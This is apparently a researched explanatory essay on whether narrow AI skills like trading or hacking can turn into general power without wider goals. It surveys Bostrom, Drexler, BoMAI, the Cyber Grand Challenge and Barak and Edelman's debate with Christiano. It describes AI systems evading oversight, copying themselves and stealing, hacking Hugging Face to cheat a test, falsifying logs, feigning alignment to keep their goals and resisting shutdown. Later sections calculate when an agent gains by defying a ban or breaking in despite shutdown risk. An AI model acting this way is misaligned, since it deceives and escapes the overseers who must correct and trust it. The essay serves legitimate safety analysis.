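# Does turning a narrow AI skill into general power require goals beyond its domain?

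## What does it mean to convert a narrow skill into general power?

A narrow AI system does one kind of task (its domain), such as playing chess, trading shares or finding flaws in software. Some narrow skills are of little use outside their domain, but others yield money, access to computers or influence over people, and whoever holds these can use them for almost any purpose. Writers on AI risk have therefore asked whether a system that is good at only one thing could become powerful in general. One answer is that it could only if the system, or a person using it, had some aim outside the domain.

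What a narrow AI system gains from success depends on its domain. A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) points out in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that the rules of chess, the objective and the feedback are all exactly specified, and that there is no outside context to know. When the game ends, the engine has only a result. A trading system buys and sells shares, and its successful trades leave money in an account. A hacking system finds security flaws and writes code that exploits them. A successful attack gives it access to a machine, and so to the machine's files, passwords, payments or computing power.

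Trading and hacking are convertible skills, meaning narrow skills whose products, such as money and access, can serve many unrelated ends. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) gives money as an example of something that helps with a wide range of goals, because it increases economic power and keeps options open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a highly capable AI with internet access could hack cryptocurrency wallets and use the money to influence people. Chess is mostly not convertible, but a person who cheats with an engine can win prize money, so convertibility depends on a skill's surroundings as well as the skill itself.

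Whether a skill converts into general power depends less on how sharply the task is defined than one might expect. A comment on the LessWrong essay *AI will change the world but won't take it over* describes hacking as fairly well specified, since people catalogue and score vulnerabilities and can verify whether an exploit works. In that respect, hacking is more like chess than like running a company. But unlike a win at chess, a successful hack can give the attacker access to computer systems that are useful for other purposes.

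### Three steps

General power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, including ones that other people oppose. Getting from a narrow skill to general power takes three steps. The system exercises the skill, it or its user keeps the gains, and one of them converts those gains by using them for something outside the skill's domain. For example, a hacking system exercises its skill when it breaks into a server, and it keeps a gain if it holds on to the password. It converts that gain if it then rents out the server and spends the income on a political campaign.

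Keeping the gains from a narrow skill depends partly on other people. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one participant imagined a share-trading AI making trillions of dollars and giving its masters significant power. Another replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets for good than let one actor dominate them like that. Ordinary gains can also be lost, since a bank can freeze an account and an administrator can lock out an intruder.

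Using the gains takes abilities that the original skill may not include. The same discussion included the example of a trading AI that could only place buy and sell orders. It could hold a fortune but be unable to hire a lawyer or rent a data centre, so someone else would have to spend the money. Another participant argued that trading might bring in some billions, but that going further would require buying companies and running them.

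Whether a system has converted a narrow skill depends on what it uses the gains to do, whatever its reason. A trading system that puts its profits into more shares stays inside trading. If it spends them on a data centre so that it can trade faster, its purpose is still trading, but this counts as conversion because buying and running a data centre is a different kind of activity.

### Bostrom's superpowers

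The best-known list of skills with this property is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent system, one far beyond human intellectual ability, wants for some reason to take control of the world, and considers how it could do so. The book names six strategically important tasks, and a system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

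| Superpower | Skills involved | What it could yield |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | A more intelligent system |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, success against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, changes in what states and organisations do |
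| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, stolen money, escape from confinement, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance, space colonisation |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Wealth, which buys influence, services and hardware |

According to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A convertible skill can be far more modest. For example, a program that steals from one badly defended bank gains money that it could convert into other kinds of power.

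Bostrom also argues that a system with one strong skill can gain others. An ability is within a system's indirect reach if the system lacks it now but could develop it with the abilities it has. A system skilled at intelligence amplification has every other intellectual ability within indirect reach, because it can improve its own design to add whatever is missing. A system skilled at strategizing might get there more slowly, by devising a plan that leads human researchers to concentrate on improving it. A participant in the reading group suggested that a system could also raise large sums through hacking or economic productivity, then use the money and ordinary human powers of persuasion to get AI researchers to build the abilities it lacks. On that route, acquiring new skills is itself a conversion, because the system spends money from hacking on something other than hacking.

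Bostrom thought it unclear whether a system could have one superpower and lack the others for long. Building a machine with any one of them seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence. His test case was a specialised engineering AI that invents molecular machines and has no other skills. He found such a system conceivable, but thought it might need a wide range of abilities to interpret what its users ask for, foresee how a design behaves in real conditions, deal with malfunctions and procure materials.

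Later AI development gives this doubt some support. Bengio and colleagues note that narrow systems outperform people at chess, predicting protein structures and detecting cancer in images. But the leading systems are generalists, because learning across many subjects makes a system better at reasoning in each. The language models that do well on hacking tests are also generalists. A general model assigned to hack may produce the same exploit as a system that can only hack, but it could do much more with whatever access or money the exploit yields.

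Bostrom's list also doesn't cover motive. In the chapter, he assumes a system that wants to seize power and leaves for later the question of how it would come to want this. The six superpowers therefore describe what a system could do with a convertible skill if it had a reason to. They aren't evidence that a system with the skill would have such a reason.

### Four things that can be narrow

People who call a system narrow may mean that it has a narrow skill, a narrow final goal, narrow knowledge of the world, or a narrow action space (the set of actions it can take). Bengio and colleagues similarly divide agency into goal-directedness, intelligence (which includes knowledge) and "affordances", the extent of a system's possible actions. They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of lost human control, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. When asking whether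 a narrow skill can be converted into general power, it helps to split intelligence further into skill at the domain's tasks and knowledge of everything else.

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake. The philosopher John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, explains it as the goal toward which everything else the agent does is tailored. An instrumental goal is one a system pursues because it helps with a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which few people have any drive to do but which averts trouble that would get in the way of most things they care about. The same paper argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. If so, great skill and wide knowledge do not by themselves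 show that a system's final goals are wide.

A goal beyond the domain is a final goal about something other than success at the domain's tasks. Goals inside or beyond the domain can be of any size. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish open-ended goals, whose content has no limit in space or time, from closed-ended ones. "Maximise pleasure" is open-ended, while "have fun tonight" is closed-ended. Similarly, "earn five per cent this quarter" and "earn as much as possible, for ever" are both goals inside the domain of trading, but they have very different horizons, meaning how far into the future results count.

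An AI system can be limited by what it knows or by the actions available to it. A chess engine has no representation of banks, so it cannot form a plan that involves one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but unable to act on the world. They also warn against treating an internet connection as a tight restriction, since human hackers achieve a great deal through one and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

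*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an imagined case that shows how the four differ. Developers use human feedback to train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code, and they connect it to the internet to look things up. It becomes a fast and cheap programmer, but the goal it has come to pursue is getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts a change. It also uses the internet to learn about the world, including that it is a neural network and that its overseers would shut it down if it did something catastrophic. Once it is confident that nobody will notice, it hacks other computers to run copies of itself, and the copies steal billions of dollars from financial systems.

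The system in this story has an extremely narrow goal and a narrow assignment, but it has broad knowledge and can take many kinds of action, and its programming skill includes hacking. Calling it "a narrow coding assistant" would leave out most of what made the theft possible. The story is speculative, and whether a system with such a goal would really steal is disputed.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a system that has broad competence but plans strategically only on a narrow set of inputs. Carlsmith also observes that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act as a fairly general agent. For example, a trading program that can only place orders may belong to a larger system in which another program pays the bills, and then the whole system needs to be examined.

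### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the claim that general power requires wider goals can be put as an argument:

1. Conversion requires someone to use the gains from a skill outside its domain.
2. That happens only if the use serves someone's goal.
3. Using the gains outside the domain does not serve a goal that lies inside it.
4. So, for conversion to happen, the system or its user must have a goal beyond the domain.

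Premise 1 follows from what conversion means. The conclusion follows only if "someone" in premise 2 covers the system and anybody who directs it or takes its gains. A thief who empties the trading system's account counts as a user here. The conclusion is about final goals. It would be nearly trivial if an instrumental goal were enough, because any deliberate use of money outside trading involves at least an instrumental goal outside trading.

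The condition in this conclusion is also only a necessary one. A system with very wide goals may still fail to turn its skill into general power, because it lacks the knowledge to form a plan or can't take the actions needed to carry one out.

The disputed premises are 2 and 3. Someone who rejects premise 2 holds that the gains from a skill can spread through markets and institutions, and change who has power, without anyone aiming at that result. Someone who rejects premise 3 will point out that a system that cares only about trading profit might have a reason to buy the data centre, even though it lies outside trading. Bostrom argues more generally that agents with very different final goals, even narrow ones, often have instrumental reasons to acquire resources.

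If the argument is sound, the next question is where a goal beyond the domain would come from. In the LessWrong comment on hacking, the question is how a system that developers trained on a short-term task acquired long-term goals. The conclusion allows the goal to come from either the system or its user, and these sources correspond roughly to the two dangers that AI safety researchers call misalignment and misuse.

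### Misalignment and misuse

A system is misaligned when it pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is a person using a system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes the two by which actor has the bad intent. In its example of misuse, an AI system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure. The system does what its user asks, and the harmful aim is the user's. In 2026, AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes this incident to misalignment.

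Shah and colleagues define misuse and misalignment by reference to the developer's intent, so their definitions fit awkwardly when the developer is the one who means harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat misuse more broadly, as a danger from whoever controls the system. This suits convertible skills better, since the owner of a trading system is well placed to abuse its profits. They add that deliberate large-scale misuse requires a system that is at least partly aligned, because people cannot carry out a plan through a system that does not reliably act on their goals. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

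Misalignment and misuse are both different from having a goal beyond the domain. Systems that break into a website to cheat on a test are misaligned, but their only goal may be to do well on the test. A fund manager who spends trading profits on a hospital has a goal well outside trading but isn't misusing anything.

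## Why might a system with no wider goals leave its power unused?

The claim that general power requires wider goals looks strongest for a simple trading program. Suppose a program estimates how much profit each order it could place would make by the end of the day, then places the order with the highest estimate. After a few good years, its account holds fifty million dollars. The program uses that balance only to calculate how large its next order can be. Like the trading AI in the reading group's example, it can only place orders, so it never compares buying shares with hiring a lobbyist.

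A trading program with no payment system can't spend the money it makes. An engineer could connect it to one, and the program could then hire a lobbyist. But the program is scored on the day's profit, and the fee would lower that profit, so hiring would score worse than keeping the money. A human trader with the same account would probably spend some of it on a house or a cause, but those wishes don't come from being good at trading.

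The example depends on a short time horizon. A program that scored orders by profit over ten years might calculate that a data centre would pay for itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine that similarly acquires resources to play better chess.

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with a researcher at Oxford, gives a reason to expect the same pattern in other systems. Garfinkel argues that making a system capable and giving it goals are usually the same process. In a thermostat, a metal strip expands with heat and cuts off the current, which explains both why the thermostat acts as if it were trying to keep the room at a steady temperature and why it succeeds. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which feedback rewards some actions over others, start out behaving almost at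 random, and the feedback gradually gives them both skill and something like an aim. If Garfinkel is right, training a system only on trades shouldn't also give it a wider goal to spend the money on.

A goal that stays inside its domain can still be bad. Garfinkel's example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded only for removing dust, and so rips open cushions and throws out dusty valuables. He expects developers to notice this long before the robot is very capable. He is less sure about jobs such as city planning, where a system might look competent while pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

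### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI of any level of ability. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a task for people, such as translating a text or designing a part. One service develops new services, so the collection can grow to cover almost any task. The collection then has general intelligence, although no single system in it needs to be an agent with its own plans.

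Drexler distinguishes competence at a task from open-ended aims by which effects the system's objective rewards. Under a bounded, or closed-ended, objective, effects that are far away or far in the future add nothing to the system's score, so it has no reason to bring them about. For example, a hacking system tasked with finding flaws in one program by Friday gains nothing from controlling a bank's server in March. Drexler adds that developers can also penalise the system for using resources and for causing side effects that people care about. Optimising the system more strongly then makes it do less outside its task, whereas writers on AI risk had often assumed that more optimisation means more danger.

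Drexler thinks people expect ambition from skilled machines because the skilled beings they know are humans, who have life goals. He traces this expectation to assumptions from biology, such as that intelligence evolves under competition and that each system has a single body and learns from its own experience. A system could use curiosity, imagination and imitation to learn an unlimited range of bounded tasks without acquiring life goals. Engineers might also train a system broadly and then extract one of its skills into a smaller system that lacks the rest.

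Drexler also argues that a system will lack abilities its task doesn't need, because they cost money and optimisation will remove them. An efficient translation system, he writes, will never plan a route for a vehicle, just as a bus will never set a land speed record. This argument has held up less well, since today's generalist language models can translate a contract, plan a journey and write an exploit.

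The argument about bounded objectives can apply even to a system with general abilities. A general model with a single narrow task may know how to launder stolen money, even though laundering wouldn't help with its task. But its restraint then depends entirely on its goals, whereas a system with only narrow abilities couldn't launder money even if its goals were bad. Writing a bounded objective also doesn't guarantee that the trained system will have a bounded goal.

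Drexler thinks AI services can still be dangerous. He regards the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour as a real concern, and expects harmful interactions between services to be routine. He also notes that bad actors could supply an open-ended aim themselves, by directing strongly optimised AI at "open-ended exploitation of internet access for wealth maximization".

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

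Autonomous hacking systems existed well before today's language models. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven computer systems played a version of "capture the flag", a contest in which hackers defend their own machines and attack their rivals', with no human help once play began.

The organisers gave every system the same programs, which contained flaws that the systems had not seen before. Each system had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and prove that it could exploit the copies its rivals were running. It also had to keep its programs working, since it lost points if a repair broke or slowed one. The winner was Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The $2 million prize went to the company, and Mayhem itself had no use for the money.

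Mayhem had a skill that could be turned into general power, but it did no harm. Its goals are one possible explanation. So far as it pursued anything, it pursued points in the contest, and breaking into a hospital would have earned none.

Another explanation is that the system had a limited set of actions available. The contest ran on an isolated network and used an operating system that DARPA had made for research. Programs could make only seven kinds of request to that operating system, while an ordinary one accepts hundreds. An exploit that worked in the contest would not have run on a bank's server.

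Mayhem also had almost no information about the world beyond the programs it analyzed. It found flaws by calculating which inputs would send a program down which path, and by feeding programs huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones caused crashes. Neither method involves representing money, owners or victims.

Since Mayhem lacked all three at once, we can't tell from the contest which of them kept it harmless. It helps a little to imagine changing one at a time. If Mayhem had been free to act on ordinary computers, it would still only have looked for flaws in the programs people gave it. ForAllSecure later adapted it to ordinary software and sold it as a testing tool. Mayhem's ignorance was enough to keep it harmless whatever its goals were. If somebody had given it the goal of getting rich, nothing would have changed, because it couldn't represent any route from a software flaw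 to a payment.

The Cyber Grand Challenge is therefore good evidence that a system can have a skill that could be turned into general power without any tendency to use it that way, but poor evidence that goals explain the difference. Showing that would require a system that knew how valuable its access was and could act on it, but didn't. General AI agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, come much closer to providing a test.

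### A general agent with no use for outside power

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a well-informed agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It learns to do any task at least as well as a human mentor, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it eventually has no incentive to seek power over the outside world.

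BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It runs in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step, BoMAI picks the actions that maximise its expected total reward from that step to the end of the episode. Rewards from later episodes don't count. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining reward in it is 0.

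Suppose BoMAI finds that it could persuade the operator to found a company that would dominate the world economy within a year. The operator would have to leave the room to found it, and by then the episode would be over and its rewards fixed, so the company would add nothing to BoMAI's total reward. If the plan made the operator leave early, it would score worse than doing the assigned task. BoMAI could therefore find a way to gain power and still have no incentive to use it.

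Two problems keep this setup from amounting to a proof. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, so it might wrongly predict that outside events affect its rewards. The rewards are also stored in computer memory, so BoMAI might consider a plan in which the operator, after leaving, unknowingly starts a process that alters the stored rewards for the finished episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, a world model that treats the stored number as the reward fits past experience just as well as one that uses the number the operator entered.

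The proof deals with both problems by making BoMAI favour models that need little memory. Each model starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs to simulate an episode. A model in which outside events change the reward needs more memory than one that tracks only the room and treats the outside world as frozen during the episode, so it starts with a lower weight. With a small enough β, a designer can make the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models as close to 1 as desired.

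The result needs these assumptions:

- No information leaves the room while the door is shut, and nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The true description of the world is among the models that BoMAI considers, and the human mentor's true way of choosing actions is among the possibilities it considers for the mentor.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's actions affect its rewards by way of the outside world needs more memory than the true model.

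The last assumption is the most open to doubt. Cohen and colleagues support it with the finding that, among above-median entries on a reinforcement learning leaderboard, programs used more memory in larger environments. This finding is only loosely related to what the proof needs. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post about the work, notes that the published version replaced the original weighting of models and made two earlier assumptions obsolete.

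The theorem also holds only asymptotically, so it gives no guarantee about what happens before the long run. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. No one can build BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still describes the agent as impractical.

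An unambitious agent may also behave badly inside the room. BoMAI has a reason to convince the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. It might even threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, since it would be indifferent to the damage. According to the paper, BoMAI can act on the world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

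BoMAI is not narrow, so it shows that an agent with wide knowledge and great skill doesn't have to seek power, as long as its rewards end before power could affect them. But most systems with convertible skills can't work in a room like BoMAI's. A trading system has to place orders and see the results, and a hacking system has to reach other machines, so their actions can change the outside world in time to change their own rewards. A short horizon alone doesn't give the same protection, because a trading system with one-day episodes might score well by taking over the computer that reports its profits.

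A designer could have the system do part of the work of a skill that can be turned into general power while it is confined to the room. For example, the operator could bring in a program's code, ask the system to find its flaws, and leave with a printed list. The system would have no use for the flaws once the door opened, and anything that happened next would depend on the operator.

### Short-term tasks and long-term goals

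In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a more practical argument in *AI will change the world but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will outperform people in many fields, including hacking. But they argue that its advantage will be in tasks that people can specify and whose results they can check fairly soon, and that most of its power will come from systems with only short-term goals.

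They distinguish short-term from long-term goals by how much planning a goal needs. They count designing a bridge as a short-term goal, along with choosing today the mix of shares that will earn most by next week. Maximising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal. They class systems that drive cars or execute trades as short-term AI, so a short-term system can still act in the world.

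Part of the argument is that skill helps less with longer-range predictions. Advanced weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin a few days ahead, but the margin shrinks in longer forecasts until no amount of skill beats a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman think business and politics are similar, and as evidence they cite cognitive tests of Swedish men, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and the heads of large companies about 0.85. They expect an AI engineer to be far more valuable than an AI chief executive.

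Applying this to Bostrom's superpowers, they write that hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, while extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in strategizing. If so, AI would be very good at obtaining access and money but have no great advantage over people in turning them into lasting power. People would also have short-term AI systems to help defend against any system that tried to gain such power.

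Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer trained with a reward each time its code passes the tests for a task. Later, it also writes the tests for its future work. It could sacrifice one task by writing a faulty test, then collect easy rewards on all the tasks that followed. They argue that it wouldn't, because training rewarded it for each task separately. They point to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word. It could make its text very predictable by repeating "blah" forever, after a few bad predictions at the start, but it doesn't. In their view, short-term training would reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal was correlated with the training objective or causally related to it.

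Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that AI would probably have its advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on such tasks could postpone the most dangerous problems. He thought the Swedish data were the essay's weakest point, since executives are quite clever on average and also need many other abilities. He mainly objected that short-term training could produce long-term goals in two ways the essay had left out.

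In one scenario, a company judges an AI system's code by results, such as what users report in the first hour. This rewards good code, but also code that hides complaints or falsifies logs. Weeks later, the company discovers the tampering and trains the system on those examples, labelled as bad behaviour. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would later catch, which would give it a goal that depends on events weeks ahead. Christiano guessed "wildly" that there was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

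The other way is deception. Suppose a system acquires a long-term goal during training. If it understands that training will alter it whenever it performs badly, it has a reason to perform well to keep that goal. It would then behave just like a system that cares only about the task, so training could not separate the two. Christiano put the chance of this becoming a serious and stubborn problem early enough to matter at about 25 per cent.

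Barak answered that a company would use separate AI systems to propose features, write code and test it, each with its own measurable objective, rather than one system for everything. Christiano agreed that companies would probably work this way, but compared it to people with no knowledge of software trying to settle arguments between senior engineers who care only about looking good today. Another participant argued that tampering would hurt the companies that used the systems, giving them a strong reason to fix it properly. Much of the disagreement is about whether companies would fix the cause or just train away each problem they found.

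Other commenters questioned the argument about prediction. One noted that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, can keep growing for a long time. This objection matters especially for convertible skills, because money is useful in many possible futures and a system can accumulate it without knowing which one will happen. Another commenter suggested that an AI system with no advantage in long-term planning would choose short plans that suited its strengths, such as hacking into as many computers as it could.

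### Long tasks in late 2026

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had so far had little success outside games and other simple settings. They expected it to struggle with long tasks, because a system that gets feedback only at the end of a long series of actions will often hit a dead end and learn little. Four years later, AI systems can do much longer tasks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the longest time horizon for software tasks in January 2026 was about five hours. Cotra, who has since joined METR, had forecast about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the best estimate was already about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

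METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But equal multiples don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

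Progress has been less even on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Barak and Edelman were too pessimistic about how far reinforcement learning would go, but the strongest results are still in the kind of work where they expected AI to excel.

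METR's time horizon measures how much work a system can complete, not how far into the future its goals extend. A week of programming that ends in working software is still a short-term task by Barak and Edelman's definition, and a model could do it without having any goals about what happens afterwards.

Longer tasks do weaken the other reasons for power to go unused. Mayhem could not have rented a server with stolen money, because it had no information about renting servers. An agent that can do a week of skilled computer work could easily do this if it had internet access and a payment account. Building lasting influence would take more of the judgment that models still lack, but many simpler ways of turning skill into power would not.

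## Can a goal inside the domain be enough?

The argument that general power requires wider goals depends on its third premise, that using gains outside a domain does not serve a goal inside it. Steve Omohundro's chess machine is the best-known counterexample. Its only goal is chess, but Omohundro argued at a conference in March 2008 that, unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

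*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A chess machine of this kind has a reason to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off, a point Omohundro repeats in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). It also has a reason to rewrite itself, since better software would improve every later game. More computing power would help too, and in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) the machine also seeks money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro doubts that barriers would do much good. For example, a machine given an aversion to changing its own code might build a second program to run the changed version.

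The chess machine has goals outside chess, such as getting money, but they are all instrumental. It collects money only to improve its chess. If paying for tutors and extra computers no longer helped, it would stop collecting, whereas a machine with a final goal of being rich would continue. Until then, an observer who saw only the money coming in could not tell the two machines apart.

One objection is that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside chess. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space of positions and moves, so it makes no sense to imagine the program leaving that space to pursue the goal. This is correct for an ordinary chess engine, which can't represent a power switch or a tutor. But Omohundro had already assumed a system that acts in the world and predicts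 the effects of its actions there. The two systems have the same goal but differ in what they know and what actions they can take.

The exact wording of the goal also matters. Omohundro imagines a register inside the machine that counts its wins. If the designers tell the machine to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. It would have no need for tutors, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the register.

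### A trading agent's sums

Omohundro's example shows that buying something outside the domain can serve a goal inside it. Whether a particular purchase does so depends on its price and how long the agent can wait for the benefit, as the following invented figures illustrate.

A trading agent's only final goal is profit, and it can make payments as well as place orders. Extra computing power would cost $30,000 and add $2,000 a day to its trading profit, so it would pay for itself after 15 days. The agent won't buy it if it counts only today's profit, but will if it counts profit over a year, because it would come out $700,000 ahead.

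Suppose the owners have forbidden the purchase. If the agent buys anyway, it has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and losing $1,000,000. This expected loss of $50,000 raises the effective cost to $80,000 and the waiting time to 40 days. The ban would deter an agent with a one-month horizon, but an agent with a one-year horizon would still buy unless the penalty exceeded $14 million at the same chance of detection.

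The agent could also spend $500,000 on lobbying for looser trading rules, which would add $5,000 a day.

| Use of the money | Expected cost | Added profit per day | Pays after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, with permission | $30,000 | $2,000 | 15 days |
| Computing power, against orders | $80,000 | $2,000 | 40 days |
| Lobbying | $500,000 | $5,000 | 100 days |
| A hospital | Any amount | $0 | Never |

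The table leaves out what the agent could have earned by keeping its money in shares. If $500,000 in shares would bring in $1,000 a day, lobbying brings in only $4,000 a day more than the shares would and takes 125 days to catch up. A very good trader therefore has less reason to spend money elsewhere than a mediocre one with the same account.

Premise 3 is false for an agent with a one-year horizon. It would buy the computers and hire the lobbyists, both of which count as conversion. The lobbying may also lead to a result that other people oppose. The premise still holds for the hospital, which the agent would fund only if the publicity brought in more money than the hospital cost to build. If the agent's horizon is a week, the premise holds for everything in the table.

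A final goal inside the domain can be enough for some conversion of narrow skill into general power, if the goal extends far enough into the future. The goal still affects what kind of power the agent collects. An agent whose only goal is profit will gather computers, information and political influence as long as they raise profit, and will ignore any that don't. But these resources could also serve other purposes, so the agent would have more general power than its goal required.

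### An agent that only has to finish a task

Profit has no natural upper limit, but an agent with a limited goal might seem safe. Suppose an agent's only goal is to complete one assigned task. It could improve its chances by getting access to an outside computer, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its overseers would notice and shut it down before it finished.

If the agent already has a 98 per cent chance of success and access to the other computer would raise this to 99 per cent, it should not break in, because its overall chance would fall to 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05 per cent. For a much harder task, where access would raise the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent, breaking in gives an overall chance of 0.95 × 0.50, or 47.5 per cent, which is almost five times the chance without access.

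In general, access is worth the risk when (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *a*, where *p* is the chance of shutdown, *a* is the chance of success without access and *b* is the chance with it. If *p* is 5 per cent, an agent that is more than 95 per cent likely to succeed without access can never gain by breaking in, however useful the other computer is. But in the nearly impossible task, the agent would still gain with any chance of shutdown up to 80 per cent.

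So the same limited goal can make an agent cautious or reckless, depending on how hard the task is. This matters especially for hacking agents, since someone may give them a target they can't break into by the permitted means. An easy task doesn't fully prevent recklessness, because even the agent with a 98 per cent chance of success would do slightly better by breaking in if the chance of shutdown were below about 1 per cent.

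Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a choice with the same structure. An agent can stay where it is, or accept some risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position. If the new position is better for every possible goal, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will take the gamble when the risk is small enough. (Expected utility is the value of each outcome to the agent, weighted by its probability.)

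These calculations assume that the agent estimates the probabilities correctly, regards shutdown only as a failure to finish, and cares about nothing except finishing. Critics of such arguments most often reject the last assumption.

### Tracing the path to the reward

A designer usually can't assign a value to everything an agent might do, but may be able to work out which things could affect its reward at all. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a criterion for this in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a diagram with the agent's decision at one end, its reward (or "utility") at the other, and the relevant parts of the world in between. An arrow from one item to another means the first directly influences the second.

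An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable X if it can change its reward through X. To test for this, we suppose that X responds as though the agent had made some decision *d*, while the decision's other effects stay as they were. The incentive is present if this would change the expected reward under every optimal way of acting, that is, if E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] given what the agent has observed. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to the reward.

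The criterion requires both that X would be useful to control and that the agent can control it. A small trading agent would profit greatly from setting interest rates, but its decisions don't affect the central bank's. Convertible skills, such as hacking or paying lobbyists, matter here because they may let an agent influence things it could otherwise only observe.

In the trading example, one path runs from the agent's decision to computing power, better forecasts, profit and then reward. Another runs from the decision to a lobbyist, the trading rules, profit and then reward. A decision to fund a hospital leads to healthier patients, but no arrow runs from their health to profit. The criterion therefore tests premise 3 more exactly. The premise fails wherever a path from the decision to the reward can pass through something outside the domain.

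Different limits on the agent cut these paths at different places:

| Limit on the agent | Link it cuts | Path that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| It can only place orders | Decision → computing power; decision → lobbyist | Decision → market prices → profit → reward |
| Its reward counts only today's profit | Later profit → reward | Decision → today's profit records → reward |
| Its reward is the profit that a separate model predicts under the present rules | Trading rules → reward | Decision → computing power → better orders → reward |
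| It knows nothing about computers or lobbyists | None | All of them, if it learns |

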